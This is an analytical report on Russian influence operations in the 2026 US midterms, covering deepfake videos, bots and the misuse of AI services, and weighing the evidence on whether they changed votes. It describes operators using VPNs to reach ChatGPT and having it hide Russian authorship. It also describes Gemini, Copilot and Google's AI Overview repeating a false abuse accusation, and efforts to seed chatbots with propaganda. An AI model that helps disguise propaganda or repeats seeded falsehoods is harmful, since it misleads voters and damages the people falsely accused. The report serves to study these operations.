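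Both studies support the lawmakers' claim about speed for Russian operations in general. However, the studies ended well before the midterm campaign, and nobody seems to have published a comparable count for 2026. NewsGuard's *Hijacking Trusted Media Brands* reports that Russian impersonation of news outlets rose by 850% in a year, but this figure measures the format's popularity rather than the use of AI, since an operator can paste a logo onto a video without AI.

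The best sign of speed in the midterm material is a set of fake videos of Brandy Zadrozny, a reporter at MS NOW who had exposed the celebrity clips. By 17 September, about two weeks after the first clips appeared, Shalev was describing videos in which Zadrozny seemed to retract the story. The operators couldn't forge a retraction until the story was out, so they had at most about two weeks to make the videos.

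The Talarico operation looks slower. AI may have sped up making the videos, but the visible delays came from weeks of preparing an account before the first post and half a day of getting influencers to spread the videos after it.

### Text and translation

OpenAI's account of the International Burke Institute, published on 25 August 2026, is unusually informative because the company could compare what the operators asked ChatGPT to do with what they then published.

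The operators were very likely in Russia, where OpenAI does not offer its models, and used virtual private networks (VPNs) to get around the restriction. They wrote their requests in Russian, asked mostly for comments in English, and told ChatGPT to hide any sign that the writer was Russian. They posted the results on Substack, Telegram, X, Facebook and LinkedIn, and many of these posts promoted articles on the institute's website. ChatGPT also drafted replies to real Substack users, German posts that criticised Ukraine and the EU, and logos for a dozen Telegram channels about Germany, the United States, France, Poland and Turkey.

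OpenAI's models did not write the website's own articles. The company checked a sample of 36 that the site linked to its supposed experts and found that 34 were copied from elsewhere, some with the wrong author's name. Other articles seem to be the product of older machine translation. One calls Germany's former government "the Svetofor coalition". Germans called it the traffic light coalition, after the colours of its parties, and "svetofor" is Russian for traffic light.

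Language models seem useful to such an operation because they can remove most of the mistakes that used to expose Russian operators with poor English. But the operators did not use a model everywhere. The description of one of the Telegram channels, American Observer, promised "a totally unhackneyed perspective on hazzy".

OpenAI's report does not mention the midterms or name any candidate in them, and the institute's main product was an index of national "sovereignty" that made Russia look good. The nearest connection is American Observer, which posed as an American outlet. One operator generated a profile picture for it and repeatedly requested summaries in Russian. The case shows how some Russian operators were using AI in the same year, which makes similar use in the midterm campaign more likely but does not establish it.

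The same is true of two other disclosures reported in the Bloomberg article *Russia, China and Iran Harness AI for US Midterm Disinformation* (Drozdiak, 2026). In October OpenAI said that a Russian operation had used ChatGPT to help set up a fake think tank and hire unwitting employees, in order to damage Ukraine's reputation in Latin America. In September Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, said it had disabled accounts that used Claude to produce material for Russian state media, including fabricated claims about Moldova's president, Maia Sandu. Leah Siskind of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, asked about the European cases, "Why wouldn't they be doing the same in the US?" The question is reasonable, but it infers Russia's behavior in the US from its behavior elsewhere.

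Hanhijärvi names Doppelgänger, Matryoshka and CopyCop (a Russian network of fake news sites) as the most active users of AI for written material. They have used it to translate, plagiarise and rewrite articles from real news sites, and CopyCop has also used it to invent journalists. Two of these networks were active in the midterms, but the replies that Doppelgänger's accounts posted there in bulk contained no text, so there was nothing for a language model to write.

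The lack of a clear midterm example is only weak evidence that the operators wrote without AI. Competent AI-generated text looks like any other competent text, and outsiders usually learn that AI was used when an AI company examines its customers' accounts. An operator who runs a downloaded model on a private computer has no such account to examine. The known cases therefore over-represent operators who used American services carelessly. Hanhijärvi notes that Russian operators have used public AI models without much concern for secrecy.

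### Accounts and audiences

Bots can run without AI. A simple script can make 15 accounts share a post at the same moment, which is all the bots in the Talarico case are known to have done. Bots also inflated the view counts of the celebrity clips, according to Political Wire's summary of a Bloomberg report, and this too requires automation but no ability to write or hold a conversation. Neither case is evidence that AI ran accounts in the midterms.

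There is more evidence from earlier operations. Hanhijärvi reports that the state broadcaster RT used a software package with AI features to spread disinformation at scale, and that operators used "AI models or automation tools" to synchronise thousands of posts aimed at Moldova. That wording shows how hard it is for outsiders to distinguish AI models from automation tools.

Bret Schafer of the Institute for Strategic Dialogue told Bloomberg that AI agents now make it easy to run an entire campaign, including reconnaissance and creating and distributing fake content. This would be a much bigger change than faster video production, because staff size would no longer limit how many conversations an operation could join. However, Schafer did not say that Russia had done this in the midterms.

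Warner's claim about targeting seems to have grown firmer within a week. In Drozdiak's article of 15 October, the senator said that AI tools "can help" foreign actors plan operations, identify audiences and make their efforts more effective. Drozdiak added that US officials and researchers feared the use of such tactics against the midterms, "although it wasn't clear they were currently doing so". On 21 October the lawmakers described AI as having already improved Russia's targeting. Congress received the October intelligence report between those dates, which could explain the change, but in that case the evidence for the firmer claim is classified.

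The public material gives little support to the claim that Russia used AI to tailor messages to each group of voters. The celebrity clips made many celebrities appear to give nearly the same speech, used the same hashtags, and were aimed at anyone on X who disliked Democrats. In Landay's report, Himes applied the words "extremely targeted" only to China.

One of Drozdiak's sources, a person familiar with US intelligence, said that Russian actors were trying to discredit individual lawmakers who had supported Ukraine. This describes whom they chose to attack, but it does not show that Russia used AI to decide who should see the attacks.

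Storm-1516 seems to target its messages by paying influencers to spread them. Linvill told NPR that Russia hires influencers who "know their audience" and belong to it, much as a shoe company would. An influencer with a large conservative following already reaches people who may believe a story about a Democrat. AI could help an operator choose which influencer to hire, but there is no public evidence that it did.

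China's use of AI for targeting is better documented than Russia's. Hanhijärvi describes leaked documents from GoLaxy, a Chinese company close to the state, whose system monitored the views of particular users and generated content customised for them. China used it to monitor public sentiment and design operations aimed at Taiwan and Hong Kong. Hanhijärvi found Russia well behind, but that research ended in September 2025. AI systems improved a great deal in the following year, so Russia could have caught up by the midterms.

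Researchers could also miss well-targeted messages, because they look for repetition in public posts and messages tailored to small groups would repeat less. The evidence therefore shows only that the Russian material they found was not precisely targeted.

### Seeding chatbots

A chatbot can pass on false material that its developer included in the model's training text or that it found while searching the web for an answer. Material in training text takes longer to reach users but can have lasting effects, while material found through a search can reach them within hours.

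The Talarico case almost certainly involved the second. Jessica Brandt describes a test by NewsGuard in *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*, which the Council on Foreign Relations published the day before the election. Almost 24 hours after the videos appeared, NewsGuard asked AI tools whether anyone had accused Talarico of sexual abuse. Google's Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot repeated the false claim. So did AI Overview, the summary that Google places above search results, and it cited pages that did not mention the matter. A correct answer would have said that the accusation came from a fake video.

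Brandt, who used to direct the government's Foreign Malign Influence Center, attributes the failure to a "data void", a subject with no reliable information yet. For several hours after a new lie appears, nearly everything written about it comes from the people spreading it. A search engine shows those pages and their sources, but a chatbot may state their claims as fact. Both companies had announced election safeguards in September, and Microsoft had warned that election information "changes quickly".

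NewsGuard showed that the chatbots would repeat the false claim about Talarico when asked about it, but the public record does not include how many voters asked. The evidence therefore does not establish Brandt's argument that the chatbots helped the claim reach a much broader audience than a social media post could. Someone who asks a chatbot about the accusation has probably heard it already. The chatbot may then persuade that person that it is true, which is a serious failure but different from spreading the claim to new people.

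It is also unclear whether Storm-1516 intended this. Brandt thinks the network may have benefited incidentally, because anything that spreads widely on X will also turn up in searches.

Other research gives mixed results on how often chatbots repeat falsehoods. Huo (2026), in *AI chatbots may be better than search engines*, reported that NPR and NewsGuard tested popular chatbots and search engines with questions based on Chinese, Iranian and Russian falsehoods. The chatbots mostly debunked the falsehoods and did better than the search engines, though the AI summaries above search results did worse. According to Drozdiak, CASM Technology, a British laboratory, reported in July that chatbots had cited a propaganda group's falsehoods as legitimate in nearly 500 of 3,000 queries. These findings need not conflict, because results depend heavily on which falsehoods the testers choose and whether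 anyone has debunked them yet.

CASM also concluded that Russian actors had deliberately targeted chatbots in preference to traditional search. The Pravda network is the one usually suspected of this, and few humans would want to read its articles. Hanhijärvi takes this as a sign that the articles are intended for machines, but adds that it is difficult to prove that this is the network's official strategy. Ukrinform's *AI manipulation* reports that the Centre, citing the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, was less guarded. The Centre said the Kremlin had launched a targeted operation to influence language models, and warned that every chatbot or search query "may become a hidden channel of influence". It offered no figures of its own, and its warning was not about the midterms.

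Some of this happens without any Russian effort. Drozdiak notes that many mainstream news companies block AI developers from collecting their articles, for copyright reasons, while propaganda sites allow it. Chatbots can also draw on state media because nobody else has written much about a subject.

### Did AI only make an old method cheaper?

Much of the record supports this view. The fake about Talarico reused the plot of the one about Walz. Hanhijärvi concluded that AI had so far been "only an addition" to the Russian toolkit, since the operators still relied heavily on cruder methods. OpenAI described AI as a supporting tool in the Burke Institute operation. Atanasova said that Matryoshka's operators "already have the recipe that works."

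Cheaper production also has limited value when the operator still has to pay for distribution. If an operator spends half the budget on making videos and half on bots and influencers, making the videos free with AI would only halve the campaign's cost.

The word "only" is harder to defend, because a large enough fall in cost can raise an operation's chance of success. An operator who makes many fakes needs just one to spread widely. If each fake had a 1% chance of doing so, a figure invented for illustration, an operation that made 19 a month would have about a 17% chance of at least one success in a month, and one that made 73 would have about a 52% chance. This calculation assumes that each fake succeeds or fails independently. Many of Matryoshka's fakes told the same story in the same clumsy way, so its real gain was probably smaller.

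AI also let the operators make clips in which familiar people appear to speak their script. Money alone could hardly have bought this, since no fee would have persuaded Julia Roberts or a working CNN-style reporter to read it, and an impressionist would not have looked like them. Older forgers could put false words under a real person's photograph or cut an interview to distort it. The clips are more convincing, although the message and the method of spreading it are old.

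The chatbots' answers about Talarico are the clearest departure from the earlier pattern. In 2024 an operator had to use bots, influencers or the press to get a false story in front of people, but in 2026 widely used products from Google and Microsoft restated one at no cost to the operator, possibly without the operator having planned it.

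## Did the campaign reach voters or change votes?

At least one of the false videos about James Talarico appeared on a very large number of screens, but nobody has publicly shown that any Russian fake changed a vote in the midterms. Appearing on a screen is the first of several steps before a post can affect an election, and there is little public evidence of the later steps.

| Step | What a researcher would need to know | Public evidence for 2026 |
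|---|---|---|
| Display | How often X showed the post | View counts, which bots can inflate |
| Reach | How many real people saw it, and how many of them could vote in that race | A second-hand estimate for one post |
| Belief | How many of those people thought it was true | None |
| Behaviour | How many stayed at home or voted differently because of it | None |
| Result | Whether those votes decided the race | Election results, which also reflect everything else that happened |

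Operators lose people at every step between publishing a post and changing a vote. Someone may scroll past the post, or believe it and still vote for the candidate it attacks. Someone who already planned to vote against that candidate may believe the post without changing their vote.

### The view counts

The two Talarico videos have the largest reported view counts. NPR reported that Alethea calculated about 857,000 views for one of them within 24 hours. According to Meduza, NBC News found more than 1.3 million views on a single post. NBC may have checked later, so the figures don't necessarily conflict. They may include many of the same views, so they should not be added together.

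Neither figure shows how many Texas voters watched the video. X counts a view when it displays a post to a logged-in user, even if the user does not play the video, and one person who sees the post on a phone and again on a laptop can add two views. The total also includes views by journalists, researchers, Talarico's supporters and people in other countries.

The Doppelgänger posts about Israel did much worse. Alethea's founder, Lisa Kaplan, said none had attracted many views, likes, replies or reposts, InternetUA reported. Kaplan still thought the messages had probably reached an audience, given the number of posts and of comments under them.

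Small audiences could add up to a large one. If ten real people had seen each of the roughly 150,000 quotations that Alethea estimated, the total would be 1.5 million views, more than NBC's figure for the Talarico post. But the quotations appeared in replies, where few people read far down, and readers had to look at the quoted post to get the message. The real total could be a small fraction of 1.5 million.

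### Bots that inflate the count

Four days before the Talarico videos appeared, Bloomberg reported that Russian operators were using "an army of bots" (quoted by Political Wire) to inflate the view counts of fake posts about celebrities and Democratic candidates. According to Meduza's summary, a clip could reach 200,000 views in its first hour and then gain no more. The posts drew almost no likes or reposts.

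That pattern is hard to explain with real viewers. When people find a post interesting, some repost it, their followers see it, and the view count rises for hours or days before leveling off. A count of 200,000 in an hour means more than 50 views a second, and real interest on that scale would not end all at once. The pattern looks much more like the work of a program that ran until it had delivered a set number of views.

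The lack of likes also suggests that few of the views came from real people. If even one real viewer in a thousand had liked a clip, 200,000 views would have produced 200 likes. Some people watch without reacting, especially when they dislike what they see, but that would not explain why the views stopped.

The Stochastic Parrot's *Russia's Bots Manufactured the Number* (2026), a machine-written comparison of press coverage, reports that Mother Jones estimated one such post reached only a few thousand real X users. If the post's displayed view count was near 200,000, only one or two views in every hundred came from a real person. An automated summary of another outlet's estimate is weak evidence for an exact number, but a figure in the low thousands is consistent with the missing likes.

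Fake engagement is also easy to get. NATO StratCom COE, a research centre on strategic communications, recorded more than 30,000 inauthentic accounts delivering over 100,000 units of fake engagement in an experiment across seven platforms. It found that commercial manipulation was still cheap.

The operators could have several reasons to inflate a clip's count, even though a high count convinces no voter by itself. It may make the clip look popular to the few real people who see it, or persuade a journalist that the clip is newsworthy. A contractor might also want a high count to show the client that the money was well spent. The public evidence does not show which of these reasons applied.

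Bloomberg's finding concerned Matryoshka's clips, so it does not establish that the Talarico figures were false. Researchers attributed the Talarico videos to Storm-1516, which relied on three accounts with large followings. Some of those followers were probably real, so a larger share of the videos' views may have been real. The Associated Press found copies still online on 27 October, some with hundreds of shares, according to MPR News. That suggests more interest than the celebrity clips drew, although bots can also share posts.

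The press accounts give only total likes, reposts and views. An hourly breakdown would show whether the Talarico count also stopped suddenly.

### How many votes could the Talarico videos have moved?

Even without that breakdown, we can work out how large an effect the videos would have needed. The closest Texas Senate race in decades was in 2018, when the Democrat Beto O'Rourke lost by 2.6 percentage points (Radcliffe, 2026, *James Talarico beats Ken Paxton in Texas Democratic breakthrough*), or about 215,000 votes.

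If Talarico had been ahead by the same number, and all 1.3 million views came from different Texans who intended to vote for him, about one in six of them would have had to stay home to erase his lead. About one in twelve would have been enough if they had voted for his opponent instead, because each switch takes a vote from him and adds one to his opponent's total.

These assumptions are far too generous to the operators. If half of the views were from bots or repeat viewers, and a fifth of the remaining viewers were Texans planning to vote for Talarico, the post would have reached 130,000 of his voters. He would still have won even if all of them had believed the accusation and stayed home. The shares are invented, but they would have to be far off for one post to decide an election in a state the size of Texas.

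The same audience would matter more in a very close race. If 15% of those 130,000 people had stayed home, Talarico would have lost 19,500 votes, which could decide a Senate race in a small state. A few hundred votes can decide a House race, so a fake could change the result there without a national audience.

The calculation also leaves out people who heard the accusation elsewhere, for instance from a copied video, a friend, or one of the chatbots that repeated it. Nobody has published an estimate of how many did.

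### The 13,000 accounts that X removed

Sunil (2026) reported in *X suspends 13,000 accounts linked to alleged foreign influence operations* that the more than 13,000 account removals X announced on 14 October included accounts linked to Iran and China. The total therefore doesn't measure the size of the Russian campaign alone, though it is sometimes mentioned alongside the view counts as a sign of that size.

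El Imparcial's *X suspende más de 13 mil cuentas vinculadas a presuntas operaciones* (2026) reports that X did not say how many accounts belonged to each country, so the Russian share could be 500 accounts or 12,000. A large Chinese share is plausible because Graphika found accounts on X from Spamouflage, a China-linked operation, posing as American voters (ABC News, *Graphika finds China-linked Spamouflage accounts posing as US voters on X*, 2026).

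A total count of Russian accounts would still reveal little about the size of the audience, because an operation with few accounts can easily have more readers than one with thousands. Doppelgänger used more than 1,000 accounts to amplify posts that hardly anyone engaged with, while the Talarico videos seem to have spread mainly through three accounts.

The number of removals also depends on how hard X looks, so it can rise even if foreign activity stays the same. The NATO centre's experiment gives some idea of how many fake accounts platforms leave up. On average, they removed just over half of those the researchers had identified, the highest rate in the series so far.

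The account that first posted the Talarico videos was created in September and was still working on 20 October, so it seems to have survived the October removals. It may have done nothing suspicious before then. Bulk removals work better against networks that post constantly than against an account prepared in advance and used once.

### What earlier research found about effects

The most relevant study of a past Russian campaign is *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter in the 2016 US election* (Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues, Nature Communications, 2023). The researchers surveyed nearly 1,500 American Twitter users several times in 2016 and, with the users' permission, matched their answers to the posts that could have appeared in their feeds. This allowed the researchers to compare users who had more exposure to Russian accounts with those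 who had less.

One per cent of users accounted for 70% of the exposure to posts from Russian accounts, and exposure was concentrated among people who strongly identified as Republicans. In the last month of the campaign, the average user could have seen about four of these posts a day, compared with 106 from national news media and 35 from American politicians. The researchers found no meaningful relationship between exposure and changes in attitudes, polarisation or voting.

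This is good evidence that a large volume of Russian posts doesn't automatically change a large number of votes. The people most exposed were already very unlikely to vote for the Democrat. The same could have happened in 2026, since Storm-1516 hired influencers whose followers already distrusted Democrats.

But the study could have missed a strong effect on a few people. One per cent of 1,500 is about 15 users, too few to show much about the effects of heavy exposure. The study also didn't assign people at random to see Russian posts, so the people it compared differed in other ways. It covered neither Facebook nor the hacked Democratic emails, which reached voters through ordinary news coverage.

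The 2026 material also differed in kind from that of 2016, when Russian staff spent months posing as ordinary Americans and commenting on whatever was in the news. The Talarico videos made one serious accusation against one candidate, two weeks before the vote. X also now shows users many posts from accounts they do not follow, so a list of the accounts someone follows would be a worse guide to what they saw than in 2016.

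Two large experiments from 2025 provide stronger evidence that AI can persuade people. *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, Nature, 2025) reports experiments in which voters talked to a chatbot that argued for one of the two leading candidates in a real election. Among about 2,300 Americans before the 2024 election, a chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris on a 100-point scale. One arguing for Trump moved likely Harris voters about 1.5 points towards him. In similar experiments in Canada and Poland, opposition voters moved by around 10 points.

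Most people whose views moved became slightly less hostile to a candidate they still intended to reject, so a move of 3.9 points does not mean that 3.9% of voters switched. The move was still about four times the effect researchers had measured for ordinary political advertisements in 2016 and 2020.

In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (*Science*, 2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues tested 19 language models on nearly 77,000 people in Britain, covering 707 political issues. The models were most persuasive when they filled their answers with factual claims, and the changes that made them more persuasive tended to make them less accurate. A conversation was 41% to 52% more persuasive than a written message of about 200 words. A month later, 36% to 42% of the original effect remained.

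Both experiments tested persuasion through conversation with a chatbot, which Russia is not known to have used in the midterms. Participants had agreed to take part and spent several minutes with a chatbot that answered their particular objections, whereas a person scrolling through X watches a fake news clip for a few seconds and gets no such answers. The researchers also measured what people said about their views or voting intentions, which may not match what they do weeks later. The chatbots that repeated the false claim about Talarico did so in answer to a question, not as part of an effort to persuade.

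The experiments show what a well-designed AI campaign might achieve if it could get voters to talk to it, so they are more useful for thinking about future elections than for judging the effect of the fakes from September and October.

Ordinary campaigning is a better comparison for those. *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (Kalla and Broockman, 2018) combined 49 field experiments on methods such as canvassing, phone calls and mail. Its best estimate of the average effect on people's choice of candidate in a general election was zero. American campaigns employ professionals who know their voters well, so a Russian contractor with a crude video would not obviously do better. However, these experiments did not test anything like a false accusation of abuse, which is more shocking than a leaflet about taxes.

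Nobody seems to have repeated the 2016 study for the midterms, and doing so would now be harder. In *The Russian Bots Went Silent. Or Did They?*, DiResta (2026) warned that researchers' access to platform data was shrinking. DiResta also noted that much of the apparent support for the claim that drone strikes had silenced Russian bots came from people's impressions that social media had become more pleasant. Such impressions don't reliably measure Russian activity, and neither does the impression that Russian fakes are everywhere.

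### The results in the targeted races

According to Shalev's headline on the eve of the count, election night would show whether the Talarico fakes had worked. Talarico won the race against Ken Paxton, the state's Republican attorney general, as projected in CBS News' *James Talarico wins Texas 2026 Senate election, flipping seat for Democrats* (2026). Cobler (2026) noted in *Talarico flips Texas Senate seat in historic Democratic breakthrough* that no Democrat had won a Senate election in Texas since 1988.

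If the operators wanted to keep Talarico out of the Senate, they failed. Their videos could still have reduced his vote, because nobody knows how many votes he would have received without them. Radcliffe's article reported him at 60% on election night while counting was still under way, so the final margin may have been rather different.

Many other things influenced the race. Radcliffe pointed to Paxton's scandals, which troubled some moderate and college-educated Republicans, and to Talarico's appeal to churchgoing voters. Cobler described the state's Senate campaigns as the most expensive in the country, and any effect of two videos would be very hard to separate from that of so much advertising. People who voted on 19 October, the first day of early voting, did so before the videos appeared.

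The fakes might have helped Talarico a little by giving his campaign a message that suited a candidate running against the establishment, though there is no evidence that it won him votes. His spokesman, JT Ennis, blamed the fakes on "the most powerful people in the world" and accused those people of protecting a corrupt political system, according to MPR News.

The Democrats won both chambers of Congress and did better than polls and projections had suggested, according to *After the Vote*, a review published on 24 November by the social media monitoring company Open Measures. Graphika had found Matryoshka attacking the Democratic candidates in nine Senate races, six of them for Republican-held seats. The Democrats needed a net gain of four seats to control the Senate, so they probably won several of these races.

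The Democrats did better than the polls predicted, which makes a large late effect against them less likely but does not rule out a small one. A late fake could have lost the party some votes while a larger late swing toward it made up for them. The comparison also cannot show whether the celebrity clips had an effect, because they began in early September and polls taken in October would already have included any effect they had.

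### Election day and the weeks after it

Researchers had told NPR that they expected more fakes around election day, aimed at voting and the processing of ballots. Similar fakes had appeared around election day in 2024. According to DFRLab's *Investigation* (2024), accounts on X posted videos with false claims of election fraud on 4 and 5 November, and one video included a fake recording of the FBI director, possibly made with AI. The posts closely resembled Matryoshka's earlier ones.

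No research group seems to have publicly attributed a similar set of election-day fakes to a Russian network in 2026. The latest documented fake with even a weak link to such a network is the false video about Troy Jackson from 28 October. Researchers may have missed some fakes or not published their findings yet.

Americans had plenty of fraud rumours without Russian help, so a Russian operator who wanted them to distrust the count would have had little to add. On election day, Open Measures saw thousands of accounts boost reports of power cuts and machine errors at polling places, along with speculation that they were deliberate attempts to stop Republicans voting. Many of the same accounts then claimed that the results were statistically implausible. The company traced the rumours to prominent accounts and online communities that had made similar claims about earlier elections.

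The rumours faded considerably after President Trump told The New York Times that he was "absolutely willing" to accept the results. He later shared posts suggesting that the election had not been "honest" and casting doubt on voting machines, but Open Measures did not see those claims spread widely or lead to action offline. This suggests that the president's statements affect trust in elections much more than a foreign bot network does, though other events that week may also have contributed to the decline in rumours.

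It also means that the scenario Warner and Himes had feared did not begin in the way they expected, at least by late November.

US intelligence agencies do not appear to have published an assessment of the campaign's effect. They may still release a report on Russia's conduct, since the declassified report on the 2022 midterms came out more than a year after the vote. But such reports normally cover what foreign governments did and intended, not whether it changed the result.

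### Was it noise?

The case that the campaign had little effect is fairly strong. Bots produced many of the views on the celebrity clips, the Doppelgänger posts drew little engagement, and the operation's most prominent target won. The best study of an earlier campaign also found no effect on votes.

According to InternetUA, Kaplan argued that Russia and other hostile governments would not continue such campaigns if they did not consider them effective. This argument is common among people who study these operations, but it is weaker than it sounds. A government can be wrong about what works, especially if the contractors it pays are the ones reporting the results. The campaigns are also cheap enough to be worth trying even if they are unlikely to succeed.

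Matryoshka's persistence is weak evidence that its campaigns work. By 11 November, eight days after the midterms, the network was already posting about Spain's parliamentary election of 29 November, according to The Insider's *Russia’s Matryoshka bot network launches new campaign ahead of Spanish general election* (2026). It used fakes to claim that aid to Ukraine was ruining European economies and that elections could not improve matters. Nobody could have properly evaluated the American campaign in eight days, so the network probably moves on to the next election regardless of what happened in the last one.

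Kaplan's other argument, about turnout, is better. She told NPR that posts in the final stretch are meant less to change people's views than to affect whether they vote, by provoking anger or fear. Turnout is a more realistic aim than persuasion. A Democrat who would never vote for Paxton might still stay home after seeing something disgusting about Talarico, and an angry Republican might make the effort to vote. The celebrity clips asked viewers not to support Democrats, which a disillusioned Democrat could do by not voting. But this argument is about the operators' likely purpose, and the public evidence doesn't show that turnout fell among people who saw the fakes.

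Harm to trust is even harder to measure, because it could build up over several elections and has many domestic causes. A voter who learns that videos of candidates are often fake may become more careful, or may stop believing real videos. Both changes would show up in a survey as lower trust, though only the second would be bad for the voter.

News reports may have spread the accusation against Talarico to far more people than the original post did, even though they called it false. Most of those people will have understood that it was a fake, but some may remember the accusation and forget the correction. If news outlets had ignored the claim, people who searched for it would have found only the fake. In September, The Insider tried to limit the harm from its own coverage by describing the celebrity clips without linking to them.

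The clearest harm was to people who were not candidates. Haya Akbik, the former intern in the fake newscast about Sherrod Brown, told the Associated Press, "It's my name, it's my reputation." The former pupil in the Talarico case had to publicly disown an accusation he had never made.
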